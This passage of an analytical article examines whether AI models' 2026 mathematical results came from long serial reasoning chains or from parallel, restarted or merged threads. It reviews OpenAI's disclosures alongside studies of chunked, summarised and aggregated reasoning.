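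At least one important result was an exception. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The position of the zeros determines how regularly the primes are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing region next to the line where the real part is 1.

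According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's repository describes this result as an exception to its standard procedure. They infer that the result needed far more than three hours' worth of compute. That is plausible, but OpenAI might instead have used several agents, given the model hints or supplied an earlier result, as it did with the Euler proof. Unlike a larger team of agents, a longer single chain would be evidence for returns to serial depth. So the phrase "a single agent from a single prompt" cannot be assumed to apply to what may be the deepest theorem in the release.

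Some of the other results depend on one another. One paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two new theorems from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result.

These links matter because serial depth can extend across runs. Suppose each of the two supporting theorems took three hours of continuous writing, and an agent then used both in a three-hour run on Hilbert's problem. If the first two runs took place in parallel, the total work is nine hours and the serial depth is six hours. Each run would have had one agent and one prompt, but the last agent would have received the earlier theorems through its prompt or a library it could read.

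An agent might instead have first reduced Hilbert's problem to two unproved statements, which other agents then proved. Or one run might have produced all three proofs, with the model splitting them into separate papers afterwards. That would help explain why the release has nearly twice as many papers as problems. The dates in the repository's file names don't show which paper came first. The Hilbert paper is dated 6 October, but one of the two papers it relies on is dated 7 October, presumably the date of its last revision.

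### What a reasoning summary can show

OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the October results. Leech and colleagues report that only these ten have published prompts. They object to the name "reasoning traces" for the summaries, which compress the model's attempts at each problem. A 10,000-token summary of work that took 1 to 20 million tokens would be 100 to 2,000 times shorter than the work itself.

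At that ratio, the usual signs of a run's structure become ambiguous. An abandoned approach may be a detour in one chain or an entire failed thread. "The model then started again" may describe a change of direction within one chain or a true restart. A passage that combines two ideas may come from a merge of two threads or from a single chain that produced both.

Explicit statements would be better evidence. For example, a statement in the summary that a second thread had received a lemma from the first would rule out a single chain. But the absence of such a statement doesn't show that there was only one chain. A model that summarises 50 threads will normally give a single account of the proof, since a reader wants to know how the proof works, and the result may look just like the summary of one chain. Even an honest and accurate summary can leave out the number of threads, the compactions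 and every run that found nothing.

OpenAI's earlier set of ten proofs, from August 2026, came with similar documents. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them the model's "narration of its thinking process". Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, writes that the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. By that description, each document is a new text written after the answer was known.

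The computer scientist Henry Yuen read one of them closely. It is about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how fast the chance of winning falls when two players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of a game at once. Yuen proved a weaker theorem in 2016, and the new proof starts from his. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes him calling the document "interesting but opaque". Yuen says the problem statement is followed by a leap of intuition to a tool called the resolvent and then by calculation, without an explanation of why anyone would have tried this approach.

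Any evidence about the run would be found at the leap. The model may have tried the resolvent first, or reached it after twenty hours of failures in one chain, or tried it in only one of many threads. The document Yuen describes is compatible with all of these histories, which differ greatly in serial depth. Seeing the failures would also have taught him more about the proof.

### First Proof

Disclosures about the results from earlier in 2026 vary, and First Proof has the fullest account of restarts. First Proof is a challenge of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions. OpenAI estimates in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten proof attempts have a high chance of being correct.

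The researcher James R. Lee says there that OpenAI was training a new model with the goal that it "can think continuously for many hours" and stay highly confident in its conclusions. This is the company's clearest public statement that it wants long serial reasoning. But it is only a goal, and "continuously" may include compaction, as it did in Anthropic's account of its coding agents.

The process that led to the submitted proofs was far from one continuous chain. OpenAI lists several ways in which people linked separate attempts:

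- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- For some proofs, they asked it to expand or clarify parts after experts had commented.
- They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts by their own judgment.

The first of these is a restart from notes that a person passes to the next attempt, and even a short hint can make a long search unnecessary. The last is parallel sampling, or a series of restarts, with people verifying the results.

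The model also changed between attempts because its training continued. It first solved problems nine and ten, and later at least three more, including problem six and, two days after that, problem four. A later success could have come from better training, a useful hint or another try.

No one can now separate these causes. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. They later developed a prompting method meant to give similar results without human help, but had tested it on only one of the proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling the effort a "chaotic sprint" whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

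### The unit-distance result

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, namely n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, where the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ greater than zero, which is a polynomial improvement.

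OpenAI stresses that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* describes this as the real technical news. Earlier systems used more intricate machinery to explore mathematical techniques systematically, whereas this model needed only chain-of-thought reasoning. In the same article, the mathematician Thomas Bloom attributes the AI's success to "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed" and to its familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

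This is better evidence for long chains than the number of agents is, because a simpler system has fewer places where threads could begin or merge. Perseverance also suggests depth, because a model must follow an unpromising path for a long time to find out whether it leads anywhere. But Bloom was judging from the mathematics, and he wrote of "paths" in the plural. A model that tries a hundred approaches most people would dismiss can look equally patient from outside whether it starts a thread for each or works through them in turn. A general-purpose model may still run threads in parallel, as OpenAI's olympiad model did.

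The model needed only one working family of arrangements to disprove the conjecture, and separate threads can test different candidates without communicating. Proving that a candidate works is more sequential. If candidates were easy to find but hard to verify, long sequential reasoning would have been useful mainly for the proof.

### The ten proofs of August

OpenAI's August results, which came from an early version of Astra, include new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and the first example of a non-sofic group. OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the public rates for Sol, another of its models.

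Readers disagree about what that sum covers. Willison takes it to be the cost of each problem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* takes it to cover all ten, which is closer to OpenAI's wording, the "total number of tokens" for "these problems". The two readings give per-problem costs that differ by a factor of ten, which affects how much parallel work each run could have contained.

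An illustrative price is $25 per million output tokens, with no charge for input. If all ten problems together cost $2,000, each used about 8 million tokens, which one chain could write in 22 hours at 100 tokens a second. If each problem cost $2,000, each used about 80 million tokens, and one chain would need more than nine days at that speed.

noze also reports what the repository's metadata records: the model was Astra, the framework was Codex and the wall-clock time was a week. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain can write 60 million tokens in that time. On the higher reading of the price, at least some threads would then have had to run side by side, unless the model wrote faster. But the metadata belongs to the repository that holds the Lean versions of the proofs. The week may cover the formalisation, or the whole project, and not the search for any one proof. OpenAI's staff also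 prepared the manuscripts together with the model after it had found the arguments, so the published text is not the end of a chain.

An attempt to repeat the results gives a firmer limit on chain length. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi reports that Alpöge had solutions to five after 24 hours. At 100 tokens a second, no chain of dependent steps could have exceeded about 8.6 million tokens in that time, however many threads the system ran. thezvi also notes that both Sol and Fable proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. So for some of these problems, success did not depend on weeks of serial reasoning or on a special program to coordinate the work.

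Alpöge's test was easier in one respect. He knew that an AI system had just solved all ten problems, so he did not have to repeat OpenAI's search for open problems within reach.

### Trying many problems is also a form of breadth

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release. Each run may have followed only one or a few chains, but the project included many runs, and the public saw mainly the ones that had worked.

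| Release in 2026 | Problems tried | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | 10 | At least 5, by OpenAI's estimate | 50% |
| Unit distances, May | A collection of Erdős problems | The one announced | Unknown |
| Ten proofs, August | About 500, according to a rumour | 10 | 2% |
| October release | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 were full solutions | 9% |

OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems before announcing the unit-distance proof, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The figure of 500 for August is hearsay that theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on in a Mathstodon post. But Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. He added that it had not spent much on each problem and could push test-time compute much further.

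Counting the failed runs raises the compute used per success. If every unsuccessful run in October used as much compute as the average successful one, the project used 12,000 hours of Pro thinking, or about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress. Most of that computation contributed nothing to the solutions and served only to find out which problems the model could solve.

Selection also distorts the three-hour average. Suppose OpenAI stopped each run after five hours of Pro thinking, and a third of the 372 successes needed one hour, a third three hours and a third five. The average would be three hours whether the other 3,628 problems needed ten hours each or ten thousand, because it would exclude any problem that needed more than five. The average describes only problems that a short run could solve, and a typical open problem may need much longer dependent reasoning.

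The success rate also has two very different possible explanations. Every problem might have had the same 9.3% chance of being solved. In that case, a second pass over the 3,628 remaining problems, with the same limits, should solve about 337 more. At the other extreme, the model might have been certain to solve the 372 problems it did and unable to solve the rest within those limits. A second pass would then solve none, and OpenAI would need longer runs, a better model or a way for attempts to build on one another. The truth is probably in between, and repeated runs on the unsolved problems would show roughly where.

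## What is lost or gained when threads are summarised, restarted or merged?

In small-scale experiments, several research groups have cut a model's chain into pieces, replaced text with summaries or merged threads, and measured how accuracy changed. Most used small open models and competition problems with short answers, which a program can mark automatically. Outsiders cannot rerun an olympiad or Navier–Stokes effort with a different structure to compare the results.

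### Chains cut at a fixed length

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested a very simple cut. Their method, Delethink, lets a model write a chunk of up to C tokens and then deletes everything except the last m. The next chunk starts from the problem, those m tokens and the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan. Nobody writes a summary. With at most I chunks, the model can write

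T = C + (I − 1)(C − m)

tokens. The main experiment used C = 8,000, m = 4,000 and I = 5, which gives 24,000 tokens. ("Markovian" is a term from probability theory for a process whose next step depends only on its current state.)

The team used reinforcement learning to train R1-Distill 1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, under these rules. They trained a second copy on unbroken chains of up to 24,000 tokens. The chunked model matched or beat the unbroken one on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on the 2025 HMMT, a tournament organised by students at Harvard and MIT. A third copy, limited to unbroken chains of 8,000 tokens, scored 5.5 points lower than the chunked model. The chunked model was therefore using work from outside its 8,000-token context, and dropping most of that work did not measurably lower its scores.

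The chunked model also kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, more than five times its training limit, while the unbroken chains stopped gaining at about the length they were trained for. It needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some AIME problems. After 150 more training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, it reached 49% on the 2024 AIME, using an average of 36,000 tokens per solution.

Part of this advantage may come from the model working for longer. When Aghajohari and colleagues applied chunking to the copy trained on unbroken chains, its score on the 2025 AIME rose by nearly four points, almost as much as reinforcement learning had added. They suggest that a model with fewer than 8,000 tokens in view behaves as if it had plenty of room left, so it keeps reasoning instead of answering. The gain was smaller with chunks of 16,000 tokens.

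Forcing an unbroken chain to continue did not have the same effect. On the 2024 AIME, the original R1-Distill 1.5B scored 29.3% with ordinary chains, 24.6% when a program added "Wait" each time the model tried to finish, and 37.2% with chunking. In one geometry problem, the model reached the correct answer, 113, after 9,287 tokens. It confirmed the answer when forced to go on, but in a later continuation it reopened settled steps and ended with 15, although the correct derivation was still in the context. For the 14B version, the three scores were much closer, at 68.9%, 70.2% and 71.8%.

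How much text must carry over from one chunk to the next depends on the model and the task. With 8,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models did about as well carrying over 1,000 tokens as 7,000. On tests that needed long chains, Qwen3 30B-A3B, a larger model trained with a much longer context window, did better when it carried over more. With 2,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models almost never finished. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, without any training in the method, did nearly as well with 16,000-token chunks as with unbroken chains, but fell behind with 8,000-token chunks.

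The team also looked for a task on which the method would fail and chose crosswords, because a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. With chunks, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well as without them on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids. A long proof that relies on many lemmas is probably more like the large crossword than like an AIME problem.

### Summaries in place of copied text

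In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a model write a summary after each stretch of reasoning. The next stretch starts from only the problem and the latest summary, and the last one ends with an answer. To teach this format, they cut 220,000 reasoning chains from DeepSeek R1 into segments of up to 4,000 tokens and had another model summarise them. They trained models of several sizes on the result and control versions on the uncut chains.

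Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 44.0% on the 2024 AIME with summaries and 32.9% without. With summaries, it wrote about 6,750 tokens per problem across the three main tests, compared with 5,990 for the control. Summaries help little when a model already solves nearly every problem in one chain. On MATH500, an easier set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 89.5% to 91.3%, while a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 93.9% to 93.1% and a 32-billion-parameter model from 96.2% to 95.8%.

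This method also worked on chains longer than most of its training examples. About 83% of the original chains were shorter than 8,000 tokens, so most training examples had only a few segments, yet accuracy on the AIME kept rising as the limit on rounds increased from one to ten. Some of that rise came from more chains finishing, because a chain that runs out of rounds gives no answer.

Summarising worked less well without training. When Yan and colleagues used prompts alone to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from summaries, it scored between 83.0% and 84.1% on MATH500, depending on which model wrote the summaries, compared with 85.5% for its unbroken chains. On the AIME, two of the three summarisers gave a small gain and the third a loss. The team attributes the losses to information that disappears over several rounds.

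A follow-up, *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train the summaries, rewarding every earlier round, including its summary, when the final answer was correct. The paper compared this with reinforcement learning on unbroken chains. The efficient version in the table also received a higher reward for finishing in fewer rounds.

| Model, 2024 AIME | Unbroken chain | With summaries | With summaries, efficient version |
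|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 38.8% (18,300 tokens) | 50.9% (23,400 tokens) | 44.0% (13,100 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.3% (17,200 tokens) | 52.3% (21,400 tokens) | 49.1% (13,500 tokens) |

For the smaller model, the efficient version beat the unbroken chain while using fewer tokens, so extra length cannot explain the whole gain. For the larger model, summaries raised the score by two points but used a quarter more tokens, so there is little evidence that they help at equal length.

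The same experiments show that the content and timing of a summary affect scores on such problems. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model did better with summaries by a separate model (32.4%) than with its own (29.5%). Afterwards, the separate model's summaries lowered its score from 50.9% to 48.4%. Interrupting it after every 5,000 tokens, instead of letting it choose where to stop, lowered its score by 2.5 points.

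### Merging parallel threads

Madaan and colleagues' Parallel-Distill-Refine runs rounds of parallel drafts and summaries, and a single thread writes the answer in the last round. In a test on the 2024 AIME with Gemini 2.5 Flash, limited to 24,576 thinking tokens per call, the method scored 90.6%. It used 442,000 tokens in total, of which 172,000 were on the path to the final answer. A single thread that revised its own answer for 17 rounds scored 90.4% with the same total, but all of its tokens were on that path, which made the path 2.6 times as long.

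Merging also scored higher than a single long chain. With OpenAI's o3-mini and a path of 49,000 tokens, merged threads scored 86.7%, repeated revision 81.5% and a long chain 76.9%. But the experiment capped each call to o3-mini at 26,624 tokens, so the long chain was not an unbroken chain of 49,000 tokens.

Accuracy depended heavily on what was passed between rounds. On the 2025 AIME, o3-mini scored 83.5% when each round started from a summary of all the drafts and 72.1% when it started from two drafts picked at random. A new thread can also inherit mistakes from its starting text. When the researchers deliberately passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply for both models, and more for o3-mini.

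More computation did not reliably solve the hardest problems. Madaan and colleagues took four problems that Gemini had missed and ran a wider search with 32 first drafts. For two of them, three drafts were correct. One of these problems went from 7 successes in 16 runs to 10, while the other stayed at 3. The other two problems had no correct drafts, and the wider search solved neither, although the smaller search had solved one of them once in 16 runs. To explain that loss, they suggest "summary drift", in which a summary gives too much weight to a wrong pattern and later rounds reinforce it, but a difference of one run could easily be chance.

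*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) merges small groups of solutions instead of the whole set. The model writes 16 solutions. To produce each of 16 new solutions, a program picks four of the old ones at random and prompts the model to combine them into a better one. Ten generations make 160 responses in total, but the longest chain in which each response depends on the one before is ten. If each response had 8,000 tokens, total work would be 1.28 million tokens and depth would be 80,000.

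Their comparisons with Qwen3-4B-Instruct separate depth from breadth unusually well. The first score in each cell is for the 2025 AIME and the second is for the 2025 HMMT.

| | Path of one response | Path of ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | 43.9% / 27.2% (1 response) | 53.3% / 39.2% (10 responses, repeated revision) |
| Many threads | 68.3% / 35.0% (160 responses, majority vote) | 73.2% / 47.6% (160 responses, merging) |

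Merging did best on both tests. It used the same number of responses as voting, so its advantage over voting came from letting later responses build on earlier ones. A single thread that revised its answer beat voting on the HMMT with a sixteenth as many responses, but it did far worse than voting on the AIME.

Merging may do more to spread good solutions than to find new ones. Venkatraman and colleagues measured the share of problems for which at least one solution in the population was correct. On the mathematics tests, this share stayed roughly level while the population's average accuracy rose towards it. On a programming test, the share fell by 6 to 8 points, so merging eliminated every correct solution to some problems. The populations also became less varied, and larger ones took more generations to settle.

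*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to merge the results of parallel threads. Each thread passes on only its final conclusion, and the program discards the reasoning behind it. In the largest setting, 32 threads pass their conclusions to 4 more, which pass theirs to a final thread. The model scored 94.5% on the 2025 HMMT in this setting, using 1.8 million tokens per problem. The 37 threads averaged about 48,500 tokens each, so the longest path, three threads in sequence, was roughly 146,000 tokens. Before this training, a single chain scored 75.4% with 48,000 tokens, and a majority vote among 256 chains scored 84.7% with 12.4 million. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 93.2% with 16,000 tokens, so a stronger model can largely make up for the lack of such a structure.

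Hu and colleagues found that passing less text between threads worked better. When they gave later threads the full reasoning of earlier ones, accuracy fell as the runs grew, and the runs soon reached the limit of the context window. They also found that one round of parallel threads used tokens much more efficiently than the same number of threads in sequence. But the model had been trained on sets of 16 to 24 conclusions, which put the sequential threads at a disadvantage because they pass on only one conclusion at a time.

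As training went on, the model also more often reached correct answers when all the conclusions it was given were wrong. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that it rebuilds a solution from partly correct evidence. It may also have got better at ignoring bad input and solving the problem afresh.

The table sets out the depth and total size of typical runs. The PaCoRe path is the estimate above.

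| Method | Model and test | Score | Total per problem | Longest dependent path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delethink, from Aghajohari and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 49% | 36,000 tokens | 36,000 tokens |
| InftyThink+, from Yan and colleagues | R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 23,400 tokens | 23,400 tokens |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine, from Madaan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME 2024 | 90.6% | 442,000 tokens, including input | 172,000 tokens, including input |
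| Recursive Self-Aggregation, from Venkatraman and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 73.2% | 160 responses | 10 responses |
| PaCoRe, from Hu and colleagues | PaCoRe-8B, HMMT 2025 | 94.5% | 1.8 million tokens | About 146,000 tokens |

### What summaries lose and what they preserve

Summaries seem to do much more harm in long agent tasks than in competition problems. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three of its runs. When models had to compact the working context and continue, their average success rate was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. Lucky selection can explain only part of the drop, since a task with a 56.7% chance of success would be solved three times in a row only 18% of the time.

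The basic difficulty is that the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as "a prediction about the session's future needs". *KVMem* (2026) puts the problem formally. If C is the compaction step, there can be two different histories H₁ and H₂ with

C(H₁) = C(H₂).

Different histories can produce the same summary. A model that sees only the summary cannot tell them apart, so it will fail if the next step depends on the difference. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) connects this to communication complexity, the study of how long a message must be for its recipient to answer a question about data that only the sender has seen. For some questions the message must be almost as long as the data, so no summariser can shorten the history much and still preserve the answer.

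Summaries tend to lose exact values, exceptions and edge cases first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). In mathematics, a proof's validity can depend on these details. Suppose a chain proves an estimate for every n not divisible by 4, but the summary omits that restriction. The next chain may apply the estimate to n = 8 and build on a false step.

A summary can also leave out work the agent has already done. *T1* (2026) describes a training run for agents that work in a computer terminal, in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because of a wrong length setting. The system used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents then repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

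Summaries can easily lose failed approaches. The mathematics prompt in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) tells the summariser to keep key insights and intermediate results but remove "false starts". Removing them saves space and may stop the next chain from following a bad idea, but it also removes the record that would keep that chain from trying the same idea again.

Other summaries preserve an error and make it look more certain. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent had acted on a specific entry in its summary. After compaction, an agent can't tell which entries record something it observed and which the summariser inferred. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original history and deleting those without support. The same problem can arise in a mathematical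 run if the summary changes "this lemma seems true" to "this lemma holds".

These losses add up over a long run. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that compacting an earlier summary loses still more information. If each compaction keeps a given fact with probability 1 − d, the fact survives k compactions with probability

(1 − d)ᵏ.

If each compaction has a d = 1% chance of losing a given fact, the fact survives 20 compactions 82% of the time, but it would survive the 1,123 compactions of h1's longest successful attempt about once in 80,000 attempts. The Lean file protected h1's code from such losses. *You don't need long context* distinguishes information that must stay in the context from information that an agent can look up when needed.

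*Turing Agent* applies this to proofs in Lean. Before compressing its history, the agent saves useful findings in a separate pool, including how it applied a library lemma, what side conditions the lemma needed and why an attempt failed. It uses completed checks as evidence for each record. The next attempt receives the records relevant to the current claim, so the agent can see that an approach failed without needing the full text of that attempt.

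### When a fresh start is worth the loss

An unbroken chain can lose accuracy too. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured drops of 13.9% to 85% as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still present. The chain's early mistakes also remain in the context.

A simple model shows when a summary should help. Suppose a chain has gone wrong with probability q and will fail unless something frees it from its mistake. A summary drops the mistake with probability e. If the chain is on the right track, the summary instead drops a fact it needs with probability d. Let s be the chance of success for a sound chain that keeps everything, and r the chance for one that has to start again. The summary then changes the overall chance of success by

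q · e · r − (1 − q) · d · (s − r).

The first term is the gain from escaping a mistake, and the second is the loss from forgetting. Take q = 50%, e = 40%, d = 10% and s = 80%. If a fresh start succeeds 30% of the time, the summary adds 6 points and subtracts 2.5. If a fresh start succeeds only 5% of the time, because the lost lemma took hours to find, the summary adds 1 point and subtracts 3.75.

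This fits the pattern of the experiments. A model can redo most of an AIME problem in a few thousand tokens, so forgetting does little harm, and escaping an error is valuable, especially for a small model that often goes wrong. In large crosswords and long agent tasks, later steps need many specific facts from earlier ones, so forgetting does more harm. Training, as in InftyThink+, can lower d, as can a store of checked results. Merging can raise e if the threads make different mistakes, but it helps little when they all make the same one.

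In the h1 result on Putnam problems, compacting every ten turns worked better than compacting every turn or every 200. This is probably both because compacting every turn gives the model many chances to lose something and because waiting 200 turns leaves a long record of failed attempts in view. A run in ordinary mathematical language has no Lean file to preserve its results, so it would probably do best with less frequent compaction unless the system stores its lemmas separately.

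## At equal compute, does one long chain beat several short ones?

On competition problems with short answers, several independent chains have usually matched or beaten one long chain with the same token budget. One long chain does better on tasks where each step needs the exact result of the previous step. The published comparisons use token budgets that a model can use up in minutes, so they are much weaker evidence about proofs that take hours.

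"Equal compute" means different things in these studies. Most match the number of tokens, some match the number of attempts, and one matches the cost in dollars. Matching tokens slightly favors the long chain, because each of its later tokens takes more attention computation than a token in a short chain.

### Revision against separate attempts

The most careful accounting of compute is in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks, including 60 competition mathematics problems, and counted every call to the model, even calls that only chose among finished answers. A single attempt at a mathematics problem could use up to 131,072 tokens, which takes about 22 minutes at 100 tokens a second.

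With four times that allowance, a model could work in either of two ways. In the parallel version, it made three separate attempts, then read all three answers and picked one. In the sequential version, it criticised its first answer and revised it if it found a fault. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 60 and the average cost per problem.

| Model | One attempt | Three attempts and a choice | Critique and revision |
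|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46 ($0.051) | 52 ($0.176) | 48 ($0.096) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31 ($0.048) | 30 ($0.156) | 30 ($0.059) |
| GLM-5 | 39 ($0.175) | 41 ($0.618) | Not run |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 ($0.026) | 35 ($0.096) | Not run |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25 ($0.038) | 27 ($0.151) | Not run |

Separate attempts raised the average score of the five models by 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. Revision raised the average score by 0.8 points for the two models that ran it, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.3. The other three models could not run it because their context windows were too small for an answer plus a full-length critique.

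The two versions had the same limit, but revision stops early when the critique finds no fault. With DeepSeek's model, revision therefore cost less than twice as much as a single attempt, while the parallel version cost three and a half times as much. Yang and colleagues also ran a cheaper parallel version with just two attempts. With the same model, it cost $0.098, almost the same as revision, and solved 47 problems to revision's 48, so the two approaches were about level at equal spending. But two attempts are a weak form of parallel sampling, because a vote between two different answers is always a tie.

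A short formula shows when revision pays. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − p) · r − p · d,

which is positive only if p < r / (r + d). If revision repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones, it helps only a model that starts below 67%. DeepSeek's model repaired two of its 14 wrong answers, one of which was an empty output, and spoiled none. Qwen3-Next repaired none of 29 and spoiled one of 31.

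Separate attempts have a different weakness in the final choice among them, and a poor selection step can make parallel sampling look worse than it is. Qwen3-Next found a correct answer to 38 problems in its three attempts but chose correctly on only 30. In programming, the selection step pulled the average score 8.6 points below that of a single attempt, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, the average rose to 3.6 points above a single attempt. Running the programs on the public test examples worked better still and took less compute.

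A stronger model made more difference than either arrangement. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems with one attempt at each, at $0.103 per problem.

### Revision that keeps returning to the same answers

Longer sequences of revisions often stop producing anything new. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) ran sequences of 60 answers in which the model either summarised its last answer and tried again, or criticised and revised it. They also ran five rounds of recursive self-aggregation, Venkatraman and colleagues' method for merging answers, with 12 answers per round. They compared these methods with 60 separate attempts, using three open models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers, 39 harder mathematics problems and 100 reasoning games.

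Rance and colleagues call a set of answers an attractor if a run that reaches it is unlikely to leave. More exactly, for any state s in the set A,

P(next state is outside A | current state is s) < ε,

where ε is a small threshold. To find attractors, they grouped answers with similar meanings and measured how often runs moved from one group to another. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor by their fourth state. On the olympiad problems, the figures for GPT-OSS 120B were 50.1% with summaries, 57.1% with critiques and 88.7% with merging.

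Settling on a correct answer is harmless, so the team compared pairs of runs on the same problem that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one run was stuck among only wrong answers and the other was not. Only one of the two runs in each of those pairs was trapped, so at least 7.7% of attractors were traps the model could have avoided. Since 74.7% of runs ended in an attractor, escaping these traps would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. The gain is modest, but the method counts only traps that another run avoided.

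The 60 separate attempts used a mixture of the three models, with one picked at random each time. GPT-OSS 120B working alone in sequence did not consistently solve more problems than these attempts did. A problem counted as solved if any answer along the way was correct, a measure called coverage. The team then ran the same mixture in sequence, picking a model at random at each step. Early attractors became 21.2 points rarer than with GPT-OSS alone, and coverage was 3.3 points higher than with the separate attempts. Since both methods now used the same models, the advantage came from building on earlier answers. NVIDIA's olympiad team had seen a related effect when attempts by a second version of its model helped more than extra attempts by the first.

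Mixing models also made runs more likely to abandon correct answers. A fixed mixture produced a correct final answer less often than GPT-OSS alone. A schedule that balanced mixing against using the strongest model raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on the olympiad problems.

In hours-long runs, attractors weaken the link between serial depth and useful reasoning. If a run settles on a wrong answer at its fourth revision and continues to its sixtieth, the last 56 revisions add depth and use compute but bring it no closer to a solution. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may be better at abandoning a failed approach.

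### A task on which voting fails

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that consists entirely of dependent steps. The model receives a list that pairs common English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model must carry out many simple steps without error, but it needs no ideas or outside knowledge.

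Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B give each total either directly or after writing out its reasoning. They sampled the direct answers enough times to use as many tokens as the written reasoning, then took a majority vote. Voting improved the direct answers only slightly, leaving them far less accurate than the answers with written reasoning. They note that in mathematics, by contrast, voting among separate chains has been highly competitive.

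The experiment is an extreme case because the parallel samples contained no written reasoning. It shows that many immediate guesses cannot replace one worked answer, but it leaves open whether one chain of 100,000 tokens beats ten of 10,000.

A simple model explains why dependent steps are so hard on voting. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

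H = ln s / ln p.

If each step is correct with probability 99%, the chance that the whole chain is correct falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. A 1,000-step task at 99% succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, so a few dozen attempts will almost certainly all fail, and voting among them won't help. If the model instead uses the extra tokens to check each step and raises per-step accuracy to 99.9%, a single attempt succeeds 37% of the time.

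Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy when they answered directly. With trained reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. A model could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel within a single forward pass, so the researchers repeated the test with matrix multiplication, which computer scientists believe is harder to parallelise, and found the same pattern.

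Sinha and colleagues also planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation. This caused models that answered directly, even very large ones, to make more mistakes in later turns, but it did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking switched on in the same way. Those models' context no longer included their thinking from earlier turns, so the result doesn't show whether a mistake inside one long chain of thought would lead to more mistakes later in that chain.

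### Budget forcing and overlong chains

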